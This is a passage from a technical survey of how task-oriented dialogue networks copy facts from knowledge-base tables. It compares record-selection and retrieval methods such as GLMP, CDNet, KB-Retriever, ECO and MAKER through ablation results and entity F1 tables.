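Comparing the two test sets can't show how new names affect copying errors in the third and fourth tasks, recommending restaurants and giving their details, although these are the obvious tasks to check. *Disentangling Language and Knowledge in Task-Oriented Dialogs* points out that, because of a mistake in how the dataset was built, both test sets have the same conditions for these tasks.

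#### Turning one fact around

The same paper shows that Mem2Seq's 84.5% depends on how the facts are stored. Mem2Seq's developers had reversed one triple in each bAbI record, making the rating the subject and the restaurant's name the object. With the original triples, Mem2Seq still gets 97.7% of replies right for familiar restaurants, but only 75.6% for new ones, and it gets no dialogue about new restaurants fully right.

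The difference arises because Mem2Seq's pointer copies only the object of a triple, and in the original data a restaurant's name is always the subject. The network can generate a familiar name from its vocabulary but cannot copy a new one from the table. Reversing the rating triple makes the name the object, so the pointer can copy it.

For the in-car navigation tables, Mem2Seq adds a triple for each place, with all the place's details as the subject and its name as the object. This gives the network one item that represents nearly the whole record. Entity F1 on the in-car data was 33.4 with these triples and 31.8 without them. The small difference suggests that storing a record's details together doesn't help much if the pointer still copies each value separately.

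The paper also tests new names in conversations between people by replacing 10% to 100% of the entities in CamRest and the in-car data. On CamRest, Mem2Seq's performance drops quickly as the share of new names grows. An older copying network's performance is much steadier, but it is poor even with familiar names.

### Taking the table away

If a system depends on its table, removing the table should make its answers much worse. Madotto and colleagues report GPT-2's scores on each domain of in-car dialogue, with and without the table in its input.

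| Domain | Entity F1 without the table | Entity F1 with the table | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 23.4 | 48.4 | 25.0 |
| Calendar | 52.3 | 72.2 | 20.0 |
| Weather | 53.7 | 62.9 | 9.1 |
| All | 39.1 | 58.6 | 19.5 |

Without the table, GPT-2 still gets two thirds of the full version's score, and more than the 33.4 that Mem2Seq gets with the table.

Overlap between the training and test tables, which Madotto and colleagues suspect, can't be the only reason GPT-2 scores well without a table. It scores 89.8 on the taxi dialogues in MultiWOZ, which have no table. It can do this by repeating what the user has said, such as the destination and departure time. Weather questions also usually contain the city and the day, which may be why the weather score falls so little without the table.

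On the bAbI dialogues, GPT-2 without a table gets 90.7% of replies right when the restaurants are familiar and 70.1% when they are new. The 20.6-point difference is a rough measure of how much memory contributes, since most of it probably comes from names and details that GPT-2 memorised during training. The other 70.1% of replies need no restaurant facts, because many replies are greetings, questions or confirmations.

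Mem2Seq's 75.6% with the original triples is only 5.5 points above GPT-2's score without a table. The comparison is approximate because Madotto and colleagues removed the database queries from the dialogues, so the two percentages don't cover exactly the same replies.

### Changing a single fact

Removing the whole table shows how much a system can do without it. A more precise test is to change one fact and see whether the reply changes to match. Tuan, Chen and Lee (2019) did this in *DyKgChat*, using chat based on two television series, a Chinese palace drama and the American sitcom *Friends*. The networks had lists of facts about the characters, such as where they live and who their enemies are.

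The researchers recorded which entity a network named in its reply. They then replaced that entity in the facts with a random one and ran the network again. The new reply should contain the substitute.

| Network | Drama: reply changed | Drama: changed to the substitute | *Friends*: reply changed | *Friends*: changed to the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemNet | 31.8% | 1.2% | 19.2% | 0.9% |
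| TAware | 68.3% | 2.0% | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| KAware | 90.9% | 13.1% | 50.9% | 2.8% |
| Qadpt | 77.3% | 66.7% | 38.6% | 30.9% |

The first three networks use attention over the facts. MemNet's reply stayed exactly the same in about two thirds of the drama tests, even though the fact behind it had changed. KAware's reply nearly always changed, but it usually didn't name the right entity. A changed reply is therefore weak evidence that a network used the new fact correctly.

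Tuan and colleagues' own model, Qadpt, starts from the entities in the user's message and follows stored relations to other entities, for example from a character to that character's home. If a relation is changed to point to a different entity, the path leads to that entity instead. This explains why Qadpt does so much better, but when a fact about *Friends* is changed, its reply still contains the substitute less than a third of the time.

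These figures aren't error rates for a task-oriented system. A chat reply often doesn't need to name any particular entity, and the right one may be two or three relations away from those in the message. The characters also stay the same throughout a series, so a model can benefit from memorising them. But unlike entity F1, the test separates memory from reading, and it would be easy to repeat with an in-car table by swapping the addresses of Valero and the hospital.

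### Training dialogues that contradict the table

All the experiments so far assume that the training dialogues match their tables. In a real service they often won't. Restaurants fill up, close or get a cancellation, while the company keeps only occasional copies of its database. When it later trains a system on old conversations, it may have only the latest copy. *DKAF* describes two ways in which this can mislead a network:

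- An old dialogue recommends La Margherita, which is no longer in the table. The network can produce the name only by memorising it.
- An old dialogue tells the user that no Italian restaurant is free, but the table now lists Prezzo. The network learns to ignore a record that fits.

To measure the harm, the researchers simulated a changing database for the bAbI dialogues and for the English part of BiTOD, which contains hotel, restaurant and attraction dialogues. They used Yelp check-ins to make restaurants unavailable more often at busy hours, and made each hotel available with a probability of 75%. They adapted each dialogue to the database at a particular time, then paired all the training dialogues with the final version of the database. As a result, 35.8% of the bAbI dialogues and 23% of the BiTOD dialogues contradicted their database. The test dialogues still matched theirs, so any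 harm had to come from training.

#### What the contradictions cost

*DKAF* doesn't report results for the same dialogues with the correct tables, so the exact drop in performance caused by incorrect tables is unknown. The gain from repairing the tables gives a rough minimum for that drop. The repair adds records that a dialogue mentions but the table lacks, deletes records that conflict with the dialogue, and fills in missing ratings. To choose which records to delete, the method hides an entity in the dialogue and checks whether removing a record makes the entity easier to predict.

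The main test used SimpleTOD, a system based on GPT-2 that takes the table as text.

| Training tables | bAbI: fully correct dialogues | bAbI with ratings hidden: fully correct dialogues | BiTOD: KB entity F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final version, unrepaired | 90.6% | 49.7% | 75.7 |
| Repaired by *DKAF* | 99.2% | 88.6% | 83.3 |

The middle column shows how a dataset can hide the problem. Restaurant names in bAbI contain the restaurant's rating, as in "resto_rome_cheap_thai_2stars". SimpleTOD could recommend restaurants in the right order by using their names, even after confusing training. When the researchers replaced the number of stars with a random letter, the share of fully correct dialogues fell to 49.7%. Real restaurant names don't contain ratings, so the version with random letters is probably closer to real use.

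The printed examples show both expected faults. In one, the user has turned down an eight-star restaurant in Rome, and SimpleTOD offers a six-star one instead of the seven-star one. In another, it recommends Falafel TLV, which isn't in the table. After training on repaired tables, it gives the right recommendation in both cases.

#### A consistent table can still be bad for training

The researchers also tried repairing the tables with a simple set of rules. These removed every contradiction from the bAbI data, whereas *DKAF* left 2.8% of the dialogues inconsistent. But the share of fully correct dialogues fell to 53.1%, compared with 90.6% without any repair.

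The rules deleted a record unless the dialogue mentioned something unique to it, such as its name or phone number. They made 1,014 deletions, compared with *DKAF*'s 207. The researchers say the excessive deletions disrupted the patterns that the network should learn. One likely reason is that the rules left few records besides those recommended in the dialogue, so the network got little practice at rejecting others.

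## Trials of remedies inside the copying network

Other researchers changed the network and kept the tables and dialogues as they were. Many of their remedies keep attention over the whole table and try to sharpen it. The usual evidence for such a remedy is an *ablation*, in which researchers remove one part of the network, retrain the rest and measure how far the score falls.

### Removing GLMP's filter

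Wu and colleagues removed two parts from the one-hop version of GLMP. One was the global pointer, which filters the memory before the reply begins. The other added the recurrent network's states to the words of the conversation, so that each word's vector reflected the words around it. The bAbI figures are for new restaurants.

| Test | Full GLMP | Without the global pointer | Without the added states |
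|---|---|---|---|
| In-car dialogues, entity F1 | 57.25 | 45.78 | 47.96 |
| bAbI task 1 (make a query), correct replies | 100% | 100% | 90.4% |
| bAbI task 2 (change the query) | 100% | 91.7% | 85.6% |
| bAbI task 3 (propose restaurants) | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.4% |
| bAbI task 4 (give details) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| bAbI task 5 (full booking) | 92.0% | 92.4% | 86.2% |

On the in-car data, the global pointer raises the score by 11.47 points and the added states raise it by 9.29. Wu and colleagues ran this experiment only once, but an 11-point difference is probably too large to be due to chance. For comparison, GLMP scores 59.97 with three hops and 53.54 with six.

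It's less clear that the filter helps by picking out the right record. Of the first four bAbI tasks, only the third requires a choice between restaurants, and the filter makes no difference there. It adds 8.3 points on the second task, where the memory contains only the conversation and no restaurants. The filter must be helping GLMP copy the right words from the conversation, such as the city that the user has switched to. Part of the in-car gain may also come from copying the right words from the conversation, because entity F1 also counts entities that the driver has already mentioned.

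On the full booking task, GLMP scores 0.4 points higher without the filter. Wu and colleagues suspect that the filter "may impose too strong prior entity probability", meaning that an item given a low number before the reply starts is hard to recover later. They add that a higher dropout rate (randomly switching off more of the network during training) reduces the problem. But 0.4 points is a very small difference to explain, since changing the number of hops moves the same score by up to a full point.

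### Keeping a record in one piece

Reddy, Contractor and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Level Memory for Task Oriented Dialogs*, blamed the triples, which link a place's type to its address only through its name. Their network stores each record whole, with a vector that is the sum of the vectors of all its values. The pointer then computes a weight $\beta_m$ for each record $m$ and a weight $\gamma_n$ for each attribute $n$, and multiplies them:

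$$P(w) = \sum_{m,n:\,v_{m,n} = w} \beta_m\,\gamma_n$$

Here $v_{m,n}$ is the value of attribute $n$ in record $m$. If Valero's record has a weight of 0.8 and "address" has 0.9, Valero's address gets 0.72. (For conversations with several database queries, the network multiplies in a further weight for the query.)

The network also keeps the conversation and the table in separate memories, so Reddy and colleagues tested the two changes in turn. These are entity F1 scores on the in-car data:

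| Domain | Mem2Seq (one memory, triples) | Separate memories, triples | Separate memories, whole records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 61.6 | 56.9 | 68.3 |
| Weather | 39.6 | 54.1 | 53.3 |
| Navigation | 21.7 | 24.0 | 44.5 |
| All | 40.9 | 44.2 | 55.1 |

(Mem2Seq's 40.9 is higher than its published 33.4. According to Reddy and colleagues, the published figure is actually recall.)

The differences between domains are more informative than the total because they are what one would expect if the triples were the problem. Whole records add 20.5 points in navigation, where drivers often ask for a type of place without knowing its name. They add nothing in weather, probably because the question usually names the city, which is the subject of the triples.

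Even so, the network misses most of the entities it should copy from the table. In the in-car test dialogues, the human replies contain 930 entities that had to come from the table. The network's replies include 37.5% of them, compared with 25.3% for Mem2Seq. For entities from the conversation, the network's share is 81.6% and Mem2Seq's is 66.2%. Some of the misses will be omissions or equally good alternatives.

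Reddy and colleagues also examined their network's errors in 100 dialogues from Maluuba Frames, a collection of conversations about booking travel packages. Wrong table entries caused by misplaced attention were the largest group, at 27% of the errors. Storing records whole therefore doesn't ensure that the network picks the right one.

### One column for each placeholder

DSR, the network with 70.3% record consistency in Qin and colleagues' comparison, goes further in tying values together. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning for Task-oriented Dialogue with Dialogue State Representation*. For each column of the table, DSR computes a separate summary $u_n$ of the conversation. It compares every cell's vector $c_{m,n}$ with the summary for that column, adds up the results across the row, and turns the totals into record weights:

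$$p_m = \text{softmax}_m\Big(\sum_n c_{m,n} \cdot u_n\Big)$$

At each step of the reply, the network predicts either an ordinary word or the name of a column. The probability of writing $w$ is

$$P(w) = P_{\text{vocab}}(w) + \sum_n P(\text{column } n) \sum_{m:\,v_{m,n} = w} p_m$$

If the network predicts "address", only addresses can fill the gap, so this route cannot produce "Valero is located at 4 miles". A wrong-attribute error can occur only if the network predicts the wrong column. GLMP lacks this strict type check, which DSR had a year earlier.

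The formula also makes a response less likely to mix values from different records. The weights $p_m$ depend only on the conversation, so they are the same for the name and the address, and both normally come from the record with the highest weight. The exception is a value that several records share, because their weights add up. Suppose that, in GLMP's example table, Panda Express has a weight of 0.4, and Toms house, Valero and Starbucks, which all have heavy traffic, have 0.2 each. DSR would name Panda Express but give its traffic as "heavy" (0.6 in total), although the table lists no traffic there.

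Given these safeguards, DSR's record consistency is surprisingly low. As with KB-Retriever, the scoring program may have guessed a different row in some cases. Other failures may come from $P_{\text{vocab}}$, since nothing in the formula stops the network from writing an address as an ordinary word. To discourage this, DSR's builders added training replies that had column names in place of the values. Their ablation on the navigation dialogues shows how much the network can do without the pointer:

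| Version of DSR | Entity F1 |
|---|---|
| Full | 56.9 |
| Without the reward for choosing a record | 46.0 |
| Without copying | 41.3 |

The reward in the middle row is an extra training signal that is larger when more of the chosen record's values appear in the conversation or the human reply. Removing it lowers performance by 10.9 points, so besides storing whole rows, the network needs to learn which one to use.

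The ablation doesn't give the value of the type check, because taking out the copying takes out the check as well.

#### Weaker restrictions

Some networks give the pointer information about entity types without forcing it to copy the right type. Eric and Manning attached a marker for one of eight entity types to the word vector of each entity in the conversation, and report that this helped with entities the network had never seen. Reddy and colleagues' attribute weights are also only a preference, because the network can still copy a distance if the distance column gets enough weight.

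Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *A Template-guided Hybrid Pointer Network for Knowledge-based Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, restrict what their network can copy from each source. The network looks up replies to similar requests in the training dialogues and uses them as patterns for its wording. One mask stops it from copying entities out of these replies, and another stops it from copying ordinary words out of the current conversation.

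Entity F1 on the in-car data is 34.8 with neither mask, 36.8 with only the mask on old replies, and 37.8 with both. When Wang and colleagues left out the mask on old replies, the network copied many incorrect entities from those replies, which had answered other drivers' questions about other tables.

### Dinner with Alex, dinner with Ana

Raghu and colleagues found a different weakness in GLMP's filter. When they examined the vectors that GLMP had learned, entities of the same type were close together, perhaps because they appear in similar sentences. They illustrate the danger with this calendar:

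| Date | Event | Invitee | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st Feb | dinner | Alex | 10am |
| 7th Feb | dentist appointment | – | 2pm |
| 8th Feb | dinner | Ana | 7pm |

If the driver asks about dinner with Alex and the vectors for Alex and Ana are nearly the same, the record for dinner with Ana matches the request almost as well, and a filter will let both records through.

The evidence for the closeness is a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map meant to keep similar vectors near each other. On GLMP's map, invitees such as "father" and "boss" form a cluster. Raghu and colleagues don't report numerical similarities, and the dinner example is an illustration, not a logged error.

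#### How CDNet separates the two dinners

Their network, CDNet, stores whole records in the same way as Reddy and colleagues' network. It adds a filter that scores each record by comparing every word $w$ of the conversation $H$ with every value in the record:

$$s_m = \sum_{w \in H}\,\sum_n \cos(w, v_{m,n}), \qquad d_m = \frac{e^{s_m}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Both dinner records get one point for the word "dinner". Alex's record gets another point for "Alex", while Ana's gets the cosine between "Alex" and "Ana". If that cosine is 0.9, the filter barely separates the two records.

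CDNet therefore has an extra loss, which adds up the cosines of all pairs $(a, b)$ of same-type entities in the table:

$$\text{Loss}_{\text{same type}} = \sum_{(a,b)} \cos(a, b)$$

Training lowers this sum, which pushes Alex and Ana apart. It could also separate values whose similarity is useful, such as "2 miles" and "3 miles".

When CDNet fills a placeholder, it multiplies the filter's weight by the record and attribute weights for that step:

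$$P(w) = \frac{\sum_{m,n:\,v_{m,n}=w} d_m\,\beta_m\,\gamma_n}{\sum_{m,n} d_m\,\beta_m\,\gamma_n}$$

The example below uses made-up step weights that slightly favour the wrong dinner. It leaves out the dentist and counts only the words "dinner" and "Alex".

| | If Alex and Ana have a cosine of 0.9 | If they have a cosine of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter weights $d_m$ (Alex, Ana) | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.73, 0.27 |
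| Step weights $\beta_m$ (Alex, Ana) | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| Combined record weights | 0.42, 0.58 | 0.64, 0.36 |
| Time that CDNet copies | 7pm (wrong) | 10am (right) |

The filter's weights stay the same throughout a reply, which helps CDNet take the date and the time from one record. But the step weights can change between placeholders, so CDNet can still mix records. The filter also adds up matches over the whole conversation, so a place can keep a high score after the driver has stopped discussing it.

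A further loss trains the filter to favour the records that best match the dialogue. Each record's target is its share of all the matches between table values and the words of the conversation and the human reply. For the reply "Valero is 4 miles away with heavy traffic", the Valero record has three matches, while Toms house and Starbucks have one each, for "heavy". If nothing earlier in the conversation matches, the targets are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. This is a clear improvement on GLMP's rule, which would have labelled the Starbucks triple as the source of "heavy", but it still assigns 40% of the target to the wrong records.

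#### How much each part is worth

Raghu and colleagues tested three changes to CDNet: removing the same-type loss, replacing its record scoring with GLMP's, and replacing it with DSR's. They reported the results in multiset entity F1, which counts repeated entities.

| Version of CDNet | CamRest | In-car |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Without the same-type loss | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| With GLMP's scoring | 64.2 | 60.6 |
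| With DSR's scoring | 62.0 | 59.4 |

The same-type loss contributes 3.0 points on CamRest but only 0.7 on the in-car data. One would expect the opposite, because the clusters appeared in vectors trained on the in-car data and confusing two people in a calendar does harm. Many CamRest tables have at most one record.

Chance may explain some of this. Raghu and colleagues trained each setting ten times to choose the best one, but don't report how much the scores varied between runs. Going by Reddy and colleagues' averages, the human replies in each test set contain roughly 1,200 entities. If each were an independent trial, a score in the sixties would have a margin of error of about 2.7 points. Comparing two versions on the same dialogues narrows that margin, but differences between training runs widen it. The 0.7-point difference could easily be noise, and the 3.0-point difference is borderline.

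Another attempt to improve the entity vectors shows the same split between datasets. *Task-Oriented Dialog Generation with Enhanced Entity Representation* (He, Wang and Chen, 2020) replaces plain word vectors with vectors that reflect the conversation and the table's structure. Its network, EER, beats GLMP by 8.0 points on CamRest but trails it by 4.5 on the in-car data, though the two networks also differ in other ways.

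### The same change can help one network and hurt another

*Contextualize Knowledge Bases with Transformer for End-to-end Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Gou, Lei and colleagues, 2020) presents COMET, which gives each value a vector that already reflects the rest of its row. COMET uses a Transformer, a network in which every item can normally draw information from every other through attention, but a mask limits each value to its own row and a summary of the conversation. The vector for Valero's address can therefore include "gas station" but nothing from the hospital's row.

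Without the mask, entity F1 on the in-car data falls from 63.6 to 49.6. Keeping the mask in only the first of the three layers that the table passes through raises the score to 59.1.

The 14-point fall measures how much COMET depends on its mask, and is weaker evidence that mixing information between rows causes many errors in other networks. GLMP has no such mask but scores 60.7 in the same comparison, well above COMET without its mask. The full COMET beats DF-Net, the best earlier network, by only 0.9 points. Other networks may keep rows apart in other ways.

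Gou and colleagues also replaced COMET's memory with older kinds, including triples and the two-level design that Reddy and colleagues favoured. The results contradict those of Reddy and colleagues:

| Memory | Reddy and colleagues: all in-car | Reddy and colleagues: navigation | COMET: all in-car | COMET: navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 44.2 | 24.0 | 59.8 | 53.0 |
| Records, then attributes | 55.1 | 44.5 | 41.4 | 19.3 |

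Giving up triples raises the navigation score by 20.5 points in one network and lowers it by 33.7 in the other, COMET. Each team had designed the rest of its network around its own memory and had less reason to tune the alternatives. Because COMET does so much better with triples than with whole records, triples can't be the main cause of wrong entities in every network.

If CDNet's entity F1 drops only slightly without its same-type loss, the result is just as hard to interpret. Close vectors may be harmless, or CDNet's step weights and other losses may make up for them. Even a large drop may not mean more wrong records, because entity F1 also penalises omissions.

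One could test Raghu and colleagues' explanation more directly by collecting the replies in which GLMP used the wrong record and checking whether that record usually contained a close neighbour of the requested entity, as Ana is of Alex. If the entities in the wrong records were no closer to the requested one than those in the table's other records, the clusters on the map would not be causing the errors.

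## Trials of systems that choose the record before writing

Most remedies inside the copying network still let the system copy each value from any record. A stricter design chooses one record first and then writes the reply from it. If the system has already chosen Valero's row, it can't attach the hospital's address to Valero's name.

### How often one record is enough

Qin and colleagues built KB-Retriever on the observation that one row usually contains everything a reply needs. They checked this on the human replies in three test sets. The most relevant row contained all the entities in 95% of replies in the navigation dialogues, 90% in CamRest and 80% in the weather dialogues. The weather figure rises to 99% if exceptions like "It's not rainy today" count as needing one row.

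Many of the CamRest dialogues have only one record to draw on, so the figure for them is less impressive than it looks. Qin and colleagues give no figure for the calendar dialogues, where an assistant may have to list several appointments.

The percentages also cover only what a reply contains, and the system may have to read more than that to write it. For example, "The nearest grocery store is Sigona Farmers Market, 3 miles away" takes all its values from one row, but the system must also read the row for Willows Market to determine that Sigona is the nearest.

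### How KB-Retriever chooses a row

To choose a row, KB-Retriever sums the vectors of all the words in the conversation to get a query $q$, and sums the vectors of the cells in each row $j$ to get $r_j$. It then compares the query with the rows in three hops, much as Mem2Seq does with triples, to get a probability $a_j$ for each row. It keeps only the row with the highest probability for the whole reply.

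The choice of column comes later and can change from word to word. At each step, the network compares its current state with the name of each column, which gives column $k$ a score $c_k$. The score of the entity in row $j$ and column $k$ is

$$v_{j,k} = t_j\,c_k$$

where $t_j$ is 1 for the chosen row and 0 for the rest. The entities then compete with ordinary words for the next place in the sentence. The name and the address come from the same row because $t_j$ doesn't change during the reply. Nothing equally strict governs the column, so "Valero is located at 2 miles" is still possible.

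Adding up word vectors also discards word order. "I want the gas station, not the hospital" and "I want the hospital, not the gas station" produce the same query, so the network must select the same row for both.

#### Guessing the right row from shared words

The dialogues aren't labeled with the right row, so the training program estimates it by counting the values each row shares with the dialogue, the same count used for record consistency. In the gas station dialogue, it picks Valero's row, which has four matches (type, name, address and traffic report), over Teavana's, which has one.

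This is a better rule than GLMP's, which labels each value separately and takes the last match. GLMP's rule would trace "road block nearby" to Teavana, the later of the two rows that contain it. Counting matches over whole rows avoids this error because the other three matches are in the correct row.

Three of Valero's four matches come from the assistant's own replies. The network has received only "gas station" when it makes its first choice, so it must learn to pick the row using only the question, although the program also used the answer to find it.

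The program guesses one row for the entire dialogue, so it can also label a late question about coffee with Valero's row. The network then trains on the wrong record.

#### Training the choice together with the reply

A network could instead learn which row to choose based on whether that row helps it produce the human reply. This is difficult when the network uses only the top row. If Valero's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.61, Valero stays on top and the reply doesn't change, so the loss doesn't indicate which way to adjust the probabilities.

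Qin and colleagues get around this with the Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth stand-in for the choice that they use only during training:

$$T_j = \frac{e^{(\ln a_j + g_j)/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{(\ln a_i + g_i)/\tau}}$$

The $g_j$ are random numbers drawn from a distribution chosen so that each row $j$ gets the largest weight with probability $a_j$. Training therefore also tries rows that the network currently rates lower. The constant $\tau$ controls how close the result is to a strict choice. Without the random numbers, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $\tau = 0.5$, and 0.999, 0.001 and almost 0 at $\tau = 0.1$. Because every row keeps some weight, training can increase the weight on Valero's row if that would make "200 Alester Ave" more likely. To keep this training stable, Qin and colleagues start from a network already trained on the guessed rows.

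These are the entity F1 scores:

| System | In-car | CamRest |
|---|---|---|
| Mem2Seq | 33.4 | 42.4 |
| DSR | 51.9 | 53.6 |
| KB-Retriever, trained on guessed rows | 51.9 | 58.0 |
| KB-Retriever, trained with the reply | 53.7 | 58.6 |

On the in-car data, restricting the reply to one chosen row improves on DSR only when the network learns to choose the row and write the reply together. DSR never excludes a row, but it uses the same record weights for the whole reply, which seems to bring most of the benefit. Later networks that attend to the whole table, such as GLMP and DF-Net, score higher than both.

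### Training the table into the network

Madotto and colleagues train the contents of the table into GPT-2, so the system does not have to choose a record at run time. They turn a training dialogue into a template by replacing its values with placeholders, as in "[poi] is located at [address]". A database query then finds every record that fits the same conversation, and a program fills in the template once for each. From 161 CamRest templates, they made 32,361 dialogues. Each generated dialogue takes its values from one query result, so the added training text contains no examples of mixed records.

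On the bAbI booking task, the resulting GPT-2 model got 99.9% of dialogues fully correct with familiar restaurants and 94.9% with new ones. The second figure isn't comparable with the 2.3% for Mem2Seq or the 21.7% for GLMP, because the generated dialogues used to train GPT-2 already included information about the "new" restaurants. The expert's count of correct entities is better evidence for the method, and by that count it scored higher than every other system on all three datasets.

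The drawback is that the model needs retraining whenever the facts change, which for a car assistant would mean whenever the traffic changed. In the in-car data, every conversation has its own table, so Madotto and colleagues had to train GPT-2 further for each test conversation. They generated an average of 162 dialogues per calendar table, 469 per navigation table and 6,629 per weather table. They also had to annotate 300 dialogues by hand to get the templates.

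Very large collections of facts are a problem too. For OpenDialKG, a set of conversations about films, books, music and sport, the templates could have produced more than a billion dialogues, so Madotto and colleagues trained on samples from a small part of its facts. Precision on entities outside the original training vocabulary rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

### Writing out the record first

Huang, Quan and Wang (2022), in *Autoregressive Entity Generation for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog*, add an explicit choice of record to this method. Their system, ECO, also learns the table from generated dialogues, but before it replies, it writes out a full record, such as one beginning "[name] graffiti [area] west [phone] 01223277977". A second decoder then writes the reply with this record in its input.

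ECO uses a *trie* to ensure that the record it writes exists in the table. A trie is a tree in which each record is a path of tokens. At each step, the program sets the probability of every token that doesn't continue a path to zero and scales up the rest to sum to 1. Suppose ECO has written "[name] Valero [address]" and gives Stanford Childrens Health's address a probability of 0.6 and Valero's 0.3, treating each address as one token. Only Valero's address continues the path, so its probability becomes 1. If ECO had begun with "[name] Stanford Childrens Health", the trie would have forced the hospital's address instead.

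The trie constrains only the record, so the reply decoder can still write any phone number, although in practice it copies well. In one published example, a user asks for the phone number, address and postcode of Graffiti, a British restaurant. GPT-2 with the table stored in its weights gives the right address and postcode but the wrong phone number, while ECO gets all three right.

The table below shows the MultiWOZ results. BART-KE is the earlier method with BART in place of GPT-2, so it is the fairest comparison for ECO. *Inform* is the share of dialogues in which the system offers a place that fits the user's goal, and *success* also requires the system to give the details the user asked for.

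| System | Inform | Success | Entity F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with the table in its weights | 72.6 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 54.5 |
| BART-KE | 70.9 | 61.4 | 39.3 | 53.0 |
| ECO without the trie | 80.7 | 72.1 | 39.8 | 56.3 |
| ECO | 83.6 | 75.4 | 40.9 | 56.8 |

ECO gains 12.7 points on inform but only 3.9 on consistency, the measure it was meant to improve. The trie adds 0.5 points of consistency, about as much as scores vary between training runs, so BART must write mostly genuine records without it.

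These low consistency scores use a different measure from Qin and colleagues' record consistency. A turn passes only if one record contains every entity in both the user's message and the reply. "There is no Lebanese food in the north, but Da Vinci Pizzeria serves Italian" would fail even if it were true. Huang and colleagues don't report a score for the human replies, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 43% is error.

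### Choosing several records and a few columns

MAKER, built by Wan and colleagues, chooses several records instead of one. It uses the pretrained text encoder BERT to encode the conversation and each record as separate vectors, then keeps the records whose vectors have the highest dot products with the conversation's vector. From a merged table of 223 records, it keeps seven.

An attribute selector then scores every attribute, using the conversation and each kept record. It averages the scores across records, giving more weight to those that match better, and removes attributes below a threshold from all the kept records. In one published example, the selector removes the price attribute when a user looks for an Italian restaurant in the north, then restores it when the user asks, "Is that restaurant cheap?" Removing unneeded attributes should prevent some wrong-attribute errors, since the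 generator can't copy a value it doesn't receive.

MAKER's generator is T5, a pretrained language model from Google. It encodes each record separately, together with the conversation, and can attend to all the records as it writes. MAKER doesn't prevent mixing, because T5 can still take a name from one of the seven records and an address from another.

The record selector learns from T5's attention. For each human reply in the training data, the program adds up the attention from the table values in the reply to each record, and trains the selector to match each record's share. If most of the attention from "Valero" and "200 Alester Ave" goes to Valero's record, the selector learns to rank that record highly for similar questions. For the attribute selector, an attribute counts as relevant if one of its values occurs in the conversation or the reply.

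Removing each part of the smaller version of MAKER had these effects on MultiWOZ entity F1:

| Version | Seven-record tables | Merged table |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 53.68 | 50.87 |
| Without learning from T5's attention | 51.05 | 48.28 |
| Without the attribute selector | 51.76 | 48.55 |
| Without the record selector | 50.67 | – |

Each part adds about two or three points. Choosing columns takes some care, since keeping a fixed number of them scored 46.89 on the merged table, worse than keeping them all.

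Wan and colleagues' list of settings shows that they switched off all three of MAKER's parts for the in-car data. The headline entity F1 of 71.3 on that dataset therefore comes from a T5 model that reads every record, and it isn't evidence that choosing records helps. The gain over KB-Retriever's 53.7 must come from other differences, most obviously the pretrained model. The merged tables are a fairer test because all three parts were on. With those tables, the larger MAKER scored 52.1 on MultiWOZ and 72.4 on CamRest, against 47.1 and 63.9 for Q-TOD.

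#### The right record in hand, the wrong one in the reply

A system that passes several records to its generator still has to choose among them when it writes. Wan and colleagues gave one generator records chosen by different methods. Three methods scored between keyword search and using each dialogue's own small table. They found the right record 76%, 83% and 86% of the time, and their entity F1 scores were 48.0, 48.8 and 49.1. Over the whole range, from keyword search to the small tables, entity F1 rose by only about 0.8 points for every ten-point gain in retrieval.

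*Retrieval-Generation Alignment for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue System* reports that two generators did worse with each dialogue's own small table than with the output of a weak retriever, even though the table always contains the right record. The paper calls this *misalignment* and suggests that the records may be too similar. Most words in a training reply are ordinary language, so the generator gets little practice in distinguishing similar records, such as those of two moderately priced guesthouses.

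That explanation fits how the small tables were made. They are supposed to hold the records that meet the user's goal, which makes them the hardest set to choose from. A weak retriever may return a more varied set in which the right record stands out. The experiment doesn't test this directly. Wan and colleagues got their best score with the same small tables and a different generator, so misalignment depends on the generator.

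The paper's remedy is to label each record with its rank, the retriever's confidence and whether the conversation has already mentioned it. T5 then uses highly ranked records more often. With the larger T5 and the merged MultiWOZ table, entity F1 was between 53.0 and 53.6, compared with 52.1 for MAKER. With the smaller T5, the two systems were level.

A generator that confuses two records can also train the retriever to confuse them. Shi and colleagues counter this with two kinds of feedback. Positive feedback raises the rank of records that make the human reply more probable. For negative feedback, the generator produces several replies, and the program picks one that the generator rates highly but has little in common with the human reply. The retriever then learns to avoid the records that made this bad reply likely.

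| Feedback to the retriever | Merged table: values found | Merged table: entity F1 | Small tables: values found | Small tables: entity F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative | 91.0% | 51.6 | 79.3% | 52.5 |
| Positive only | 88.0% | 50.3 | 72.9% | 51.5 |
| None | 83.5% | 48.1 | 76.7% | 50.5 |

("Values found" is the share of the correct values that the top seven records contain, or the top three for small tables.)

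With small tables, retrieval was worse with positive feedback alone than with no feedback, yet entity F1 rose. Shi and colleagues think the generator came to favour the records the retriever returned most often. This helps in dialogues that need one record, which are the majority, and hurts in those that need several, so the average score can rise while the system gets worse at these harder requests.

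#### Retrieval in 2024 and 2025

Some later systems try to make the retriever's choice more precise. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *What are the Generator Preferences for End-to-end Task-Oriented Dialog System?* that irrelevant attributes can distort a comparison between the conversation and a whole record. If a driver says "I'm on Amherst St and need gas", for example, the street name matches Sigona Farmers Market and Teavana, neither of which sells gas. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A New Multi-level Knowledge Retrieval Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, also retrieve at both the record and attribute levels.

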